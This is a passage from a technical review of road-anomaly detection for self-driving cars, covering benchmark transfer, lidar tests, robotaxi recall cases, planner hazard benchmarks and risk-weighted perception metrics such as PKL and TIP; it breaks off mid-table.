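The camera may matter as much as the country. UNO loses 28 points of AuPRC when it is trained on European images, and 38 when it is trained on Indian images but tested on the dashcam videos. Those videos also show different scenes, so not all of the 38-point loss is due to the camera. Still, a company that replaces its cameras can't assume that the old score applies, even if its cars stay in the same city.

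FPR95 makes some of these failures look more complete than they are. Over the whole scene in the stills, UNO trained on Cityscapes has an FPR95 of 93%, but it detects 79% of anomaly pixels with false alarms on 5% of normal pixels. The remaining anomaly pixels are so hard to detect that reaching 95% requires flagging nearly everything. Pixel scores don't show whether the missed fifth consists of the edges of many obstacles or of whole obstacles.

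Poor visibility had a similar effect, even after training on Indian data. At night, at dawn or in rain or fog, RbA's whole-scene AuPRC fell only from 80% to 75%, but its FPR95 rose from 3% to 74%, so AuPRC alone greatly understates the decline.

### Methods built on large pretrained models

Changing the training images barely affects PixOOD's results. It uses features from a pretrained vision model and makes a statistical decision for each pixel. SAFe also uses large pretrained models. The next table compares both methods with RbA and UNO on the dashcam videos. All four methods were trained on Cityscapes.

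| Method | Pretrained features | AuPRC, road only | AuPRC, whole scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | Yes | 85.8% | 28.7% |
| PixOOD | Yes | 84.3% | 4.8% |
| UNO | No, trained for road scenes | 49.1% | 37.2% |
| RbA | No, trained for road scenes | 37.9% | 24.6% |

The two methods that rely on pretrained features, PixOOD and SAFe, transfer far better on the road. Laskar and colleagues suggest another explanation for PixOOD, that methods scoring pixels separately generalise better on the road than methods scoring whole masks. But SAFe averages its scores over segments and still does well, so the pretrained features probably explain at least part of the improvement, though two methods are weak evidence.

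PixOOD loses this advantage when the whole scene is scored, and UNO leads. Laskar and colleagues explain that roads look fairly uniform from place to place, whereas PixOOD flags many random pixels in the clutter beside them. Obstacles on the road matter most for crashes, but the road-only result is not sufficient, because people had already marked where the road was and the scoring ignored everything else. A vehicle has to find the edge of the road on its own, which is harder where the edge is unclear, as it often is in India. If its software mistakes a market stall for part of the road, it will treat PixOOD's false alarms there as obstacles on the road.

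PixOOD is stable, but it isn't accurate enough for ordinary driving either. Its FPR95 on the stills is 5.1%, more than a hundred times SAFe's rate on RoadObstacle21, which was already too high.

### Lidar, bad weather and new locations

Lidar supplies its own light, so it may cope better than cameras with night and unfamiliar surfaces. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a lidar and six cameras on a car. Its 52 sequences cover clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and night, with both staged and naturally occurring obstacles. The sequences with unknown objects come from different places than those without. The team is based in Ingolstadt, Germany, and doesn't name the recording locations, so DriveOSS tests new places and weather but not another continent.

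The methods score lidar points instead of pixels, so their results can't be compared directly with those from the image benchmarks. The best all-round method, LIDO, scores a random obstacle point above a random ordinary point 92% of the time, but when set to catch 95% of obstacle points, it also flags 33% of ordinary points (its FPR95). The test set includes bad weather, but 77% of its obstacle points come from clear scenes, so the overall figures are a limited guide to performance in bad weather.

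Adding camera images to the lidar made known classes easier to recognise in familiar conditions, but the benefit mostly did not extend beyond those conditions. For one network, the camera raised the average overlap with the correct labels by 13.5 points on the ordinary sequences but lowered it by 2.7 points on the test sequences. It also worsened the ranking of unknown objects under all five scoring rules that Yan and colleagues tried. For another network, the camera improved the ranking under some rules and worsened it under others.

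The same scoring rule can perform quite differently on different networks. The rule behind RbA ranked obstacle points above ordinary ones 90% of the time with one lidar network and 51% with another, which is no better than guessing. A rule's good score on one network is therefore weak evidence about a vehicle that runs the rule on another.

Yan and colleagues also set each method's threshold to catch 95% of obstacle points at one group of locations, then kept that threshold for another group, as engineers would have to do before sending a vehicle somewhere new. At the new locations, of all the points that LIDO flagged or that belonged to an unknown object, only about 1% were both flagged and part of an unknown object.

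## What the vehicle does with a flagged region

Even if a detector flags the right pixels on any road and with any camera, the argument still depends on its third premise, that the vehicle responds correctly to what the detector flags. The planner needs accurate estimates of how far away the object is, whether it is really there, how it moves and what would happen if the vehicle hit it. An error in any of these estimates raises c, the chance of a collision despite detection, or makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

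### From a patch of pixels to an object on the road

With a single camera and a flat road, software can estimate the distance from the place where the object touches the ground:

Z = f · H / v

Here f is the focal length in pixels, H is the height of the camera above the road, and v is the number of pixel rows between the horizon and the bottom edge of the flagged region. A car at 100 km/h needs 78 m to stop. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 m above the road, a box at that distance touches the road about 38 rows below the horizon.

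A box 30 cm high covers about eight rows at that distance. If the flagged region leaves out the bottom three, it still overlaps the box by about 60%, so at an overlap limit of 50% the benchmark counts the box as found. But the formula then overestimates the distance. When the estimate reaches 78 m, the car is 72 m from the box, and if it brakes as planned, it hits the box at about 30 km/h. The car can avoid the collision by correcting the estimate on the way and braking about 10% harder. A bump that tilts the camera by a tenth of a degree causes an error of similar size. The formula is much less accurate for an object in the air. If a plastic bag is floating half a metre above the road 40 m ahead, the formula places it at 60 m.

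Many automated vehicles therefore also measure distance with lidar, radar or a second camera. These sensors may detect an obstacle that the camera model misses, such as a grey box on grey asphalt. An occupancy estimate may also detect it. To make one, software divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and estimates whether each is filled, regardless of what fills it. But these methods also have trouble with small, distant obstacles. A lidar that sends out a beam every 0.1 degrees gets about five points from the box at 78 m and three at 100 m.

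Tracking the region over several frames then filters out flickers and lets the vehicle keep track of an object that it briefly fails to detect. Zoox, a robotaxi company, recalled its software in 2025 because a stopped vehicle could in rare cases lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). A benchmark of single images can't reveal this kind of failure.

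Tracking also provides the object's speed, but only after some time. If each distance estimate can be off by 2 m, two estimates taken 0.1 seconds apart can make a stationary box appear to move at 40 m/s. Taking the estimates a second apart reduces the maximum error to 4 m/s, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 m in that second. Even with a good speed estimate, the software can predict the wrong movement. *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024) summarises a recall of 444 Waymo vehicles whose software could wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle. A towed vehicle is large and belongs to a known class, so better anomaly segmentation would hardly have helped.

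### A plastic bag and a concrete block

Suppose a plastic bag and a concrete block both appear 30 cm wide and high. At 78 m, each covers 59 pixels, and a perfect detector produces the same mask and gets the full score for both. But a car travelling at 100 km/h should avoid the block, while it can safely hit the bag and may cause a crash by braking for it.

The car has four options, and the mask is not enough to choose between them:

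- **Brake.** The car needs 78 m.
- **Steer round the object.** Moving two metres sideways takes about 53 m at 100 km/h, if the car reacts after half a second and its sideways acceleration stays below 4 m/s². At 50 km/h, steering takes 27 m and braking 23 m, so braking is the shorter option. Steering also needs free space beside the car.
- **Drive over it.** With 15 cm of ground clearance, a car can pass over a plank 12 cm high but not over one 20 cm high. At 78 m, the two planks differ in height by two pixel rows.
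- **Ignore it.** This is right for the bag, and for a block that lies outside the car's path.

Hardness is the most difficult property to judge because it does not directly affect an object's outline. Software can look for signs of softness, such as fluttering, or recognise the object as a bag. But anomaly segmentation is meant to work without recognising the object, so a high anomaly score is little evidence of whether the object is hard.

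The consequences can be large. In another invented example, a car meets 2 concrete blocks and 5,000 plastic bags per million km, all directly in its path. One in 10,000 unnecessary hard brakings leads to a collision, and the car always detects objects early enough to stop.

| Response | Blocks hit | Collisions after unnecessary braking | Total per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every flagged region | 2 | 0 | 2 |
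| Brake for every flagged region | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brake only for blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detector is perfect in all three rows, with an AuPRC of 100%. In denser traffic, where perhaps one in 1,000 unnecessary brakings leads to a collision, braking for everything would cause 5 collisions per million km, more than ignoring everything would. Counting collisions makes braking look slightly worse than it is, though, since hitting a concrete block at 100 km/h is probably worse than most rear-end collisions.

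If both kinds of collision were equally bad, the car should brake whenever the chance that the object is a block exceeds the chance that braking causes a collision. When the chance that braking causes a collision is one in 10,000, the car should brake even if it is 99.9% sure that the object is a bag. With a truck ten metres behind, it may be better to hit the bag. The right action therefore depends partly on the traffic behind the car, which the forward camera doesn't show.

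What the car should do also depends on where the object is. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for planners, gives the example of a vehicle that blocks the road. The automated car may have to stop if the vehicle is in the lane, should yield if it is in the conflict area of an intersection, and can carefully drive past if there is enough room beside it.

### Harm from unnecessary braking

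The risk of a rear-end collision after a false alarm depends on how long the vehicle brakes. Suppose two cars are driving at 100 km/h, and the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes as hard as the car in front (6 m/s²). If the front car brakes for one second and then continues, the gap shrinks by 9 m. If it brakes to a stop, the gap shrinks by 42 m, which is more than most drivers leave. A false detection that disappears after a few frames is much less dangerous than a tar patch that the detector keeps flagging until the car reaches it.

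The best official evidence of such harm concerns Zoox. NHTSA analysed hard braking by Zoox vehicles and found that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. Zoox recalled 258 units of its software in March 2025. According to NHTSA (2025), the vehicle could brake hard unexpectedly when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. In both situations the software wrongly expected a collision, but the road user was real, so a perception benchmark would count the detection as correct.

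Sudden braking can also injure people inside the vehicle without a collision. In 2026, the news site TechCrunch reported on injuries to test drivers in Waymo and Zoox vehicles, using data from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* puts the number at more than 20. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, a company that employs test drivers for Waymo reported 11 injuries in 2025, most from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that the vehicles often braked for "phantom debris", meaning objects that weren't there.

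These injuries show that false alarms do harm, but the OSHA data are incomplete and don't include the distance driven, so we can't calculate an injury rate from them. Test vehicles may also run less mature software than robotaxis in public service. The collision formula leaves out such injuries because its last term counts only false alarms that lead to a collision, so a full estimate of harm would need another term for them.

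Engadget also cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found that automated vehicles often make dangerous stops for harmless objects at the side of the road. Flagging such an object is a false alarm for the vehicle, but a benchmark can count it as a success. RoadAnomaly21 gives a detector credit for flagging an anomaly anywhere in the scene, and RoadObstacle21 counts a stuffed toy as much as a tree stump of the same size.

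### Recalls of robotaxi software

US manufacturers have to file a report with NHTSA when they recall a product. The companies write these brief reports themselves, but some show which step failed. The reports can't show how often each step fails, because only some failures lead to a recall. They also don't mean that robotaxis are unusually dangerous. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a US road safety institute funded by insurers, puts Waymo's crash involvement rate 68% below that of human drivers, based on about 80 million km of driverless travel.

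#### A utility pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over at low speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*. NHTSA (2024) describes the defect only as a possible failure to avoid "a pole or similar object", but The Robot Report quotes Waymo as saying that a software error "assigns a low damage score" to the pole. The map also lacked the hard edge of the road at that point.

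Software can hardly assign a damage score to something it hasn't detected, so the failure was probably in estimating the pole's hardness. An anomaly score would have added little, because poles are one of the 19 Cityscapes classes and a correct anomaly map would not flag them. A road obstacle map might flag the pole if it counted the ground beneath as drivable, but the software had apparently already detected the pole. AZPM's *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* reports that Waymo improved the software's response to poles and added hard road edges to its map.

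#### Floodwater in San Antonio

Detection also worked on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo reached a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo writes that the vehicle detected potentially impassable water and "proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept it away but nobody was hurt. The vehicle's response was wrong, and the recall report doesn't give a cause. The vehicle may have misjudged the depth, which the outline of the water doesn't show.

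An anomaly score would have been a poor warning here, even if the vehicle had needed one. The road anomaly benchmarks mainly label objects, and RoadObstacle21 treats wet asphalt as ordinary road. Early methods scored poorly where the sun reflected off a wet road, and a method can improve its score in those scenes by learning to ignore water.

Waymo first responded by restricting when and where its vehicles drive. This lowers λ, the number of encounters in the collision formula, but doesn't change how the vehicle responds to each one. But online videos later showed two Waymos stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company suspended service in Dallas and five other cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

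#### Construction zones on freeways

In April 2026, Waymo vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven more entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones that marked the closure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The report therefore does not show whether recognition, the choice of action, or both failed in any one case.

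A good detector would flag each traffic cone on the road as an obstacle. The vehicles may have done this correctly, since they drove between the cones, but they failed to treat the row as a barrier. A planner that used only a perfect obstacle map could make the same mistake, because the map would show free road between two cones. Waymo's remedy includes better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for avoiding them, and a lower speed whenever the vehicle detects that it may be in one.

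#### Smoke at a fire scene

A perception failure is a more likely cause of the problem behind Zoox's July 2026 recall of 105 vehicles. On 20 June, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. It then braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The scene had no cones until first responders put them out, after the vehicle had reversed with remote guidance.

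An anomaly map might have helped more in this case than in any of the others. Smoke would probably raise the anomaly scores of ordinary pixels, as artificial smog did in the tests by Gao and colleagues. A vehicle could slow down when scores suddenly rise across the whole image. However, a benchmark counts those high scores as false alarms. The correction that Gao and colleagues propose removes changes that affect the whole image, so it could raise the benchmark score and suppress the warning.

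#### Flexible bollards in Austin

Potter's *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards* describes a passenger's video from August 2026. A Tesla with nobody in the driver's seat turns into a part of the street that is closed to traffic with flexible plastic posts. It stops at the posts, creeps forward, pauses, and then pushes through them. Nobody was hurt.

The stop suggests that the car detected something, but a video can't show what the software detected or why the car drove on. An obstacle detector could have flagged the posts, because they stand on the road. If the software classified them as soft, it was correct, since such posts bend on impact. The car still shouldn't have driven over them, because they mark an area closed to cars. Classifying hardness correctly would have prevented the Waymo crash in Phoenix, but it could have contributed to the error here.

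### Seven planners and images with added hazards

ExceptionDrive tests the response to hazards on a larger scale. Luo and colleagues combined 850 scenes from nuScenes with 21 kinds of hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from a hidden spot or a collapsed road surface. A vision-language model selected 3,446 of the 17,850 combinations as suitable. An image editor then added the hazards to the photographs, changing as little else as possible. After an automatic quality check, 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes remained. People inspected 168 of them and accepted 163.

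The human driver's recorded path can't serve as the correct answer, because it may lead straight through the added hazard. Luo and colleagues instead mark a four-sided hazard region on the ground and compare it with the area that the vehicle would sweep along its planned path. They use four measures:

- **Unsafe Rate (UR)** is the share of edited scenes in which the planned path enters the hazard region.
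- **Hazard Clearance Compliance (HCC)** is 0 if the path enters the region. Otherwise it is the closest distance divided by the required distance, up to a maximum of 1.
- **Hazard Proximity Response (HPR)** is highest when the closest distance equals the required one, and falls if the vehicle comes nearer or stays farther away.
- **Counterfactual Trajectory Shift (CTS)** is the average distance between the paths planned for the original and the edited scene.

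If d is the closest distance and s the required one, a path that stays outside the region has

HCC = min(d / s, 1) and HPR = s / (|d − s| + s)

With a required distance of 1 m, for example, the scores are as follows.

| Planned path | HCC | HPR |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the hazard region | 0 | 0 |
| Passes at 0.5 m | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Passes at 1 m | 1 | 1 |
| Passes at 3 m | 1 | 0.33 |

The next table shows results for seven planners from published research. The fourth column is HCC divided by the share of paths that stayed outside the region, a rough average for those paths alone.

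| Planner | UR | HCC | HCC of paths outside the region | CTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 96% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 93% | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 91% | 1.68 m |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 70% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 57% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 57% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 62% | 1.25 m |

ST-P3, a planner from 2022, has the best HCC, at 21.03%. HCC averages partial scores, so this is not the share of scenes that ST-P3 handled correctly. All seven planners enter the hazard region in more than three quarters of the scenes. OmniDrive has less than half the HCC of Impromptu VLA, but their unsafe rates differ by only four percentage points. Most of the HCC gap comes from how much room OmniDrive leaves when it avoids the hazard.

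ST-P3's lead is also smaller than it looks. For the four planners with published results by hazard type, the overall HCC matches a simple average over the six types. Conflicts with signals and traffic rules, only 3.6% of the scenes, get the same weight as hazards that appear suddenly, which make up 25.6%. If every scene counted equally, HCC would be about 20.1% for ST-P3 and 19.8% for Impromptu VLA.

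Adding a hazard shifts the planned paths by 1.3 to 2.2 m on average, mostly along the direction of travel. So the planners react to the edited images, but often too little or in the wrong way. Impromptu VLA reacts the most, but its planned path still enters the hazard region in 79% of the scenes.

These unsafe rates are not crash rates. No vehicle drives the planned path, so the planner can't correct it a moment later. For some tasks, the hazard region is an area where the vehicle has to yield, not a solid object. The vehicle also keeps its speed from the original recording, when its driver had no reason to slow down, and some hazards may be too close to avoid at that speed. The main results also don't show how often the original paths cross the same regions. If that share were 95%, an unsafe rate of 78% would mean that the planner avoided some hazards, but if it were also 78%, adding the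 hazards would have made no difference to the rate.

The benchmark adds no harmless objects that the vehicle should ignore, such as a plastic bag, so a planner that stopped for everything could get an excellent HCC and UR. HPR might reveal this excessive caution, but Luo and colleagues use it only as a supplementary measure.

None of the seven planners receives a separate anomaly map, so the results don't show whether better detection would help. Another experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closer to testing this. A general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chooses one of five strategies for a scene. Without help, it picks an acceptable one 51.9% of the time. When another model first describes the hazard and recommends a strategy, this rises to 70.7%, and the share of choices that are not cautious enough falls from 45.5% to 29.2%. But the type of hazard and a suggested response are much more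 information than a flagged region provides.

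## Metrics that weight errors by risk or by their effect on the planner

Missing a box in the vehicle's lane matters for planning, while missing one beside the road usually doesn't, but a pixel score counts both by their size in the image. Some researchers have therefore proposed scores that give dangerous errors more weight. Others feed the detector's output into a planner and measure how much detection errors change the plan. Most of this work deals with cars, pedestrians and other known classes, so it doesn't carry over directly to unknown objects.

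### A weight for every wrong pixel

Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, adapt intersection over union (IoU), the overlap score that Cityscapes uses. They multiply each wrongly labelled pixel by a weight w:

IoU_w = ΣTP / (ΣTP + Σ(FP + FN) · w)

For a given class, TP stands for correctly labelled pixels, FP for pixels wrongly assigned to the class, and FN for pixels of the class that the model misses. A weight of 1 everywhere gives ordinary IoU, and a weight of 2 makes an error count double.

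The first examples of the formula use two weights, one for nearness to the camera and one for the vulnerability of the class. All of them have an ordinary IoU of 0.47. For a person, the weighted score falls from 0.46 to 0.37 as the nearness weight rises. The experiments on Cityscapes combine five weights.

| Weight | When it is high |
|---|---|
| Crowding | Many people or riders are near the pixel |
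| Confidence | The model is unsure of its label |
| Location | The predicted class is unusual in that part of the image |
| Time to collision (TTC) | The pixel shows something close to the camera |
| Cost | The mistake could lead to severe injury, such as labelling a person as road |

For the TTC weight, Breitenstein and colleagues assume a speed of 50 km/h and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, which gives a critical distance of up to 60 m. They divide the distance to each pixel by this critical distance. Because the assumed speed is the same for every pixel, the weight depends only on distance, so a parked car and an oncoming car at the same distance get the same value.

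The weighting barely changed the mean score on the ordinary Cityscapes validation images, from 80.23% to 80.35%. On a small set of hand-picked difficult images, it lowered the mean score from 74.12% to 72.33%. For images with unusual objects, the type closest to road anomalies, the score rose slightly, from 80.1% to 80.5%. Each type had only three images, so these differences are weak evidence either way.

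In another test, Breitenstein and colleagues relabelled part of a person as road. The image's ordinary score was then 60.7%, close to the average, while its weighted score was 56.0%. They consider this gap a sign that the weighted score reflects the danger. But they don't report the weighted score before the change, and a different, unaltered image had a larger gap, 63.3% against 57.0%.

Some of the weights would work against the detection of road obstacles. Suppose that a model confidently labels a crate in the lane as road, and that nobody is nearby. The confidence weight is then close to 0 because the model is sure, the location weight is close to 0 because road is normal there, and the crowding weight is also close to 0. Each weight ranges from 0 to 2, and w is twice their average if all five are equally important. At 40 m the TTC weight is about 0.67, so even with the highest possible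 cost weight,

w = 2 · (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.67 + 2) / 5 ≈ 1.07

The missed crate would count almost exactly as much as it does in ordinary IoU.

### Safety scores for a whole scene

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, score whole objects instead of pixels. Their metric, which dates from a 2020 conference, starts with standard measures of detection and tracking and then lowers the result in several ways:

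- **Accuracy.** Nearby objects need a more exact outline than distant ones.
- **Relevance.** The metric predicts where every object will be during the time the car needs to brake, plus 10%. If an undetected object would come too close, it multiplies the score by 0.9 for a collision with almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for a risk of serious injury, or 0 for a probable death. The worst object in each frame determines the factor.
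- **Time.** The score falls if the system needs more than 0.1 seconds to detect an object that has become dangerous. It reaches 0 when the delay is as long as the braking time.

Volk and colleagues give the example of a street scene from KITTI with nine objects. The system detects five and has no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its recall 56%. But one of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car could hit at a deadly speed, so the safety score is 0. Volk and colleagues increased the speeds in the recording to produce this collision course, so the example does not show a real near miss. Because the miss multiplies the score by 0, the score would be the same if the system had missed all nine objects, and it can't rank two systems that each miss such a cyclist.

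The metric can reverse a ranking based on the share of objects detected. On a simulated motorway, the detector YOLOv3 found 23% of all objects and RRC only 4%, but RRC had the higher safety score, 0.19 against 0.14. Volk and colleagues explain that RRC found more of the objects that mattered for a collision. Both scores are in the lowest of their five categories, "insufficient, high risk of fatality".

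Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, present a simpler successor that also covers lane detection. For each object, they multiply its criticality C, meaning how necessary it is to detect it, by the severity I of a possible collision. One part of criticality comes from TTC in seconds:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 · (TTC − 2.5)))

This is about 0.99 at 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. The metric also calculates values for near misses and for vehicles behind the car, then uses the highest. The severity comes from injury models that researchers fitted to real accidents. The object score is

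S_obj = 1 − (16·w₀ + 4·w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16·c₀ + 4·c₁ + c₂ + …)

where c is an object's criticality and w is C · I. Detected objects presumably have a w of 0. The worst miss counts 16 times and the next worst 4 times, so many good detections can't easily hide one dangerous miss.

In a simulated example, a car approaches an intersection and its system misses a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames, S_obj falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the ordinary F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93. EPSM then combines S_obj with a lane score:

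S = 1 − [((1 − S_obj)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵) / 2]^(1/5)

The fifth powers give the worse score more influence. If S_obj is 0.04 and the lane score is a perfect 1, S is about 0.16, whereas a simple average is 0.52. A last step adjusts the result according to whether a missed object lies in the lane the system detected.

The evidence for EPSM comes from 159 simulated scenarios, all containing an accident. Statistical sensor models produced the detection errors. The results show that EPSM can fall sharply when F1 doesn't, but without accident-free scenarios for comparison, they can't show that a higher score goes with fewer crashes.

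Neither metric is ready for road obstacles. Their severity categories cover people and vehicles, not tyres or concrete blocks, so someone would first have to decide how hard each unknown object is. S_obj also has no term for false alarms, so a system that reported obstacles everywhere could get a perfect object score, although a vehicle using it could barely drive.

### What time to collision leaves out

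TTC assumes that the car and the object keep their speed and course, so a deer standing on the verge has no finite TTC, even if it is about to jump. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues found the same weakness for pedestrians in simulated accident scenarios (*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Of the pedestrians that TTC marked as critical, 99% were critical, but it found only 3% of all critical pedestrians. Their own method, which marks out the area a pedestrian could reach, found 45%. The 3% figure depends partly on what counts as critical, and they say there is no standard definition.

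Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For a stationary object at distance R, a car at speed v with a reaction time t needs a deceleration of

b = v² / (2 · (R − v · t))

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h must brake at 2.7 m/s² to stop for a box 40 m away and at 6.1 m/s² for one 20 m away. A miss is scored by the highest deceleration it requires, and a false alarm by the average deceleration multiplied by its duration. One false detection stayed ahead of a car for 19 seconds and amounted to 7.2 m/s of unnecessary braking.

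Kaul and colleagues tested three detectors on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another collection of driving recordings. On nuScenes, 32% of the misses that required braking harder than 3 m/s² had a TTC above 4 seconds, so a typical TTC threshold would have left them out. But the braking score also produced many false warnings. About 90% of the missed cars it rated as critical were outside the automated car's path, because the calculation only checked whether a collision was physically possible and ignored lanes.

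When Kaul and colleagues projected each vehicle along a single course instead, the number of critical or worse misses fell from 2,946 to 47. The three detectors' counts of critical missed cars differed by only about a third. The number of errors counted as dangerous can therefore depend mostly on the metric's rule for what is in the way.

Weighting by effort doesn't make rankings stable across data sets either. Two of the three systems were AB3DMOT and CenterPoint. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT's false detections of cars caused 1.5 times as much unnecessary braking as CenterPoint's, but on Argoverse 2 they caused less than half as much as CenterPoint's. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find failures to examine, not to certify safety.

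### Planning KL-divergence

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, avoid setting weights by hand. They run a planner twice, once with the correct objects and once with the detector's, and compare the results. Their planner is a neural network that divides the surroundings into squares of 30 cm and estimates how likely the car is to be in each square at several moments over about the next four seconds. Planning KL-divergence, or PKL, is

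PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL(p(x at t+Δ | true objects) ‖ p(x at t+Δ | detected objects))

where x is the car's position, t the current time and Δ the time ahead. The KL-divergence between two probability distributions P and Q is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

It is 0 if P and Q are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to what is likely under P. A perfect detector therefore has a PKL of 0.

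The network learned from about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths in nuScenes. Without any hand-set rule, PKL penalised misses more when the missed vehicles were closer or faster. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a standard score that combines precision with errors in properties such as position and size, hardly changed with distance or speed. In a leading detector's output, the error with the worst PKL score was a false object directly in front of the car. False pedestrians beside a car waiting at a traffic light barely affected the PKL score.

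Philion and colleagues also chose 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS disagreed and asked online workers which of two sets of detection errors in each scene was more dangerous. The workers sided with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This supports PKL over NDS when the two conflict, but the study tested opinions about danger rather than crashes. Some workers probably misunderstood the task, since their comments described the car as hitting things when the pictures only showed detection errors.

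### Errors that matter without changing the plan

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that the size of a change in the plan is a poor measure of harm. If a detector reports a traffic cone where there is none, the car may make a long but harmless detour. If it slightly misplaces a real cone, the plan may change only a little, but the car may hit the cone. When a car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, an error that makes it choose the other side changes the plan a great deal but does no harm.

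An error can also bring the planner close to a wrong decision without changing the plan. To include such cases, Li and Yang assume that a planner gives each possible action a utility, a number for how desirable its consequences are, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Their score, TIP, is

TIP = min over a of [(U_det(a*) − U_det(a)) − (U_true(a*) − U_true(a))]

Here a* is the best action given the true objects, a is any alternative, and U_true and U_det are the expected utilities given the true and the detected objects. TIP is 0 if no alternative's expected utility rises relative to that of a* when the detected objects replace the true ones, and it is more negative the larger such a rise is.

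In one example, a cone stands beside the car's path, but the detector places it in the path. Continuing carries a penalty of 10 if the cone is in the path and 0 otherwise, while a hard stop always carries a penalty of 5.

| Information given to the planner | Utility of continuing | Utility of stopping | Advantage of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Detected position | −10 | −5 | −5 |

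The advantage falls by 10, so TIP is −10. If the detector placed the cone just outside the path, and passing that close carried a penalty of 4, the advantage would fall from 5 to 1. The car would still continue, but TIP would be −4. PKL might also change somewhat, since it compares probabilities as well as the most likely path. But Li and Yang found many recorded scenes in which PKL was almost 0 and TIP was not. In one scene with a low PKL, a false detection led to a planned change in braking more than 70 times as abrupt as the usual limit.

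TIP also treats distance differently from PKL. Li and Yang removed from the detections a stationary vehicle ahead of a car that was driving at 14 m/s and needed about 30 m to stop. PKL penalised the nearest misses most. TIP gave the worst score to a miss at 30 m, because the car could barely have avoided that vehicle but would have hit one at 20 or 25 m anyway. However, detecting an obstacle at 20 m can still lower the impact speed, so a utility that counts only whether a collision happens would understate the harm of missing it.

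Li and Yang had ten drivers judge 258 pairs of scenes in which the metrics disagreed. The drivers favoured TIP over NDS in 82% of comparisons and over PKL in 61%. The advantage over PKL is modest, and these judgements are also about perceived danger.

### One scene, three metrics

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h. One box is in its lane, 40 m ahead. Another is on the verge, 10 m ahead and 3 m to the side. Both are 30 cm wide and high. If the car's camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the box in the lane covers 225 pixels and the box on the verge covers 3,600. One detector keeps missing the box in the lane, and another keeps missing the box on the verge. Neither has false alarms.

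Plain IoU is 3,600 / 3,825, or 94%, for the detector that misses the box in the lane and 6% for the other. For the distance-weighted score, take only the TTC weight of Breitenstein and colleagues and scale it so that

w = 4 · (1 − distance / 60 m)

A wrong pixel then counts 1.33 times at 40 m and 3.33 times at 10 m. The scores become

Misses the box in the lane: 3,600 / (3,600 + 225 · 1.33) ≈ 92%

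Misses the box on the verge: 225 / (225 + 3,600 · 3.33) ≈ 2%

For the planner-based score, simplify PKL to a single choice between slowing down and keeping speed. Assume that the planner slows down with a probability of 95% when it receives both boxes, 5% without the box in the lane, and 94% without the box on the verge. The first miss gives

0.95 · ln(0.95 / 0.05) + 0.05 · ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 2.65

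and the second gives about 0.001.

| Metric | Misses the box in the lane | Misses the box on the verge | Which miss counts as worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IoU (higher is better) | 94% | 6% | Verge |
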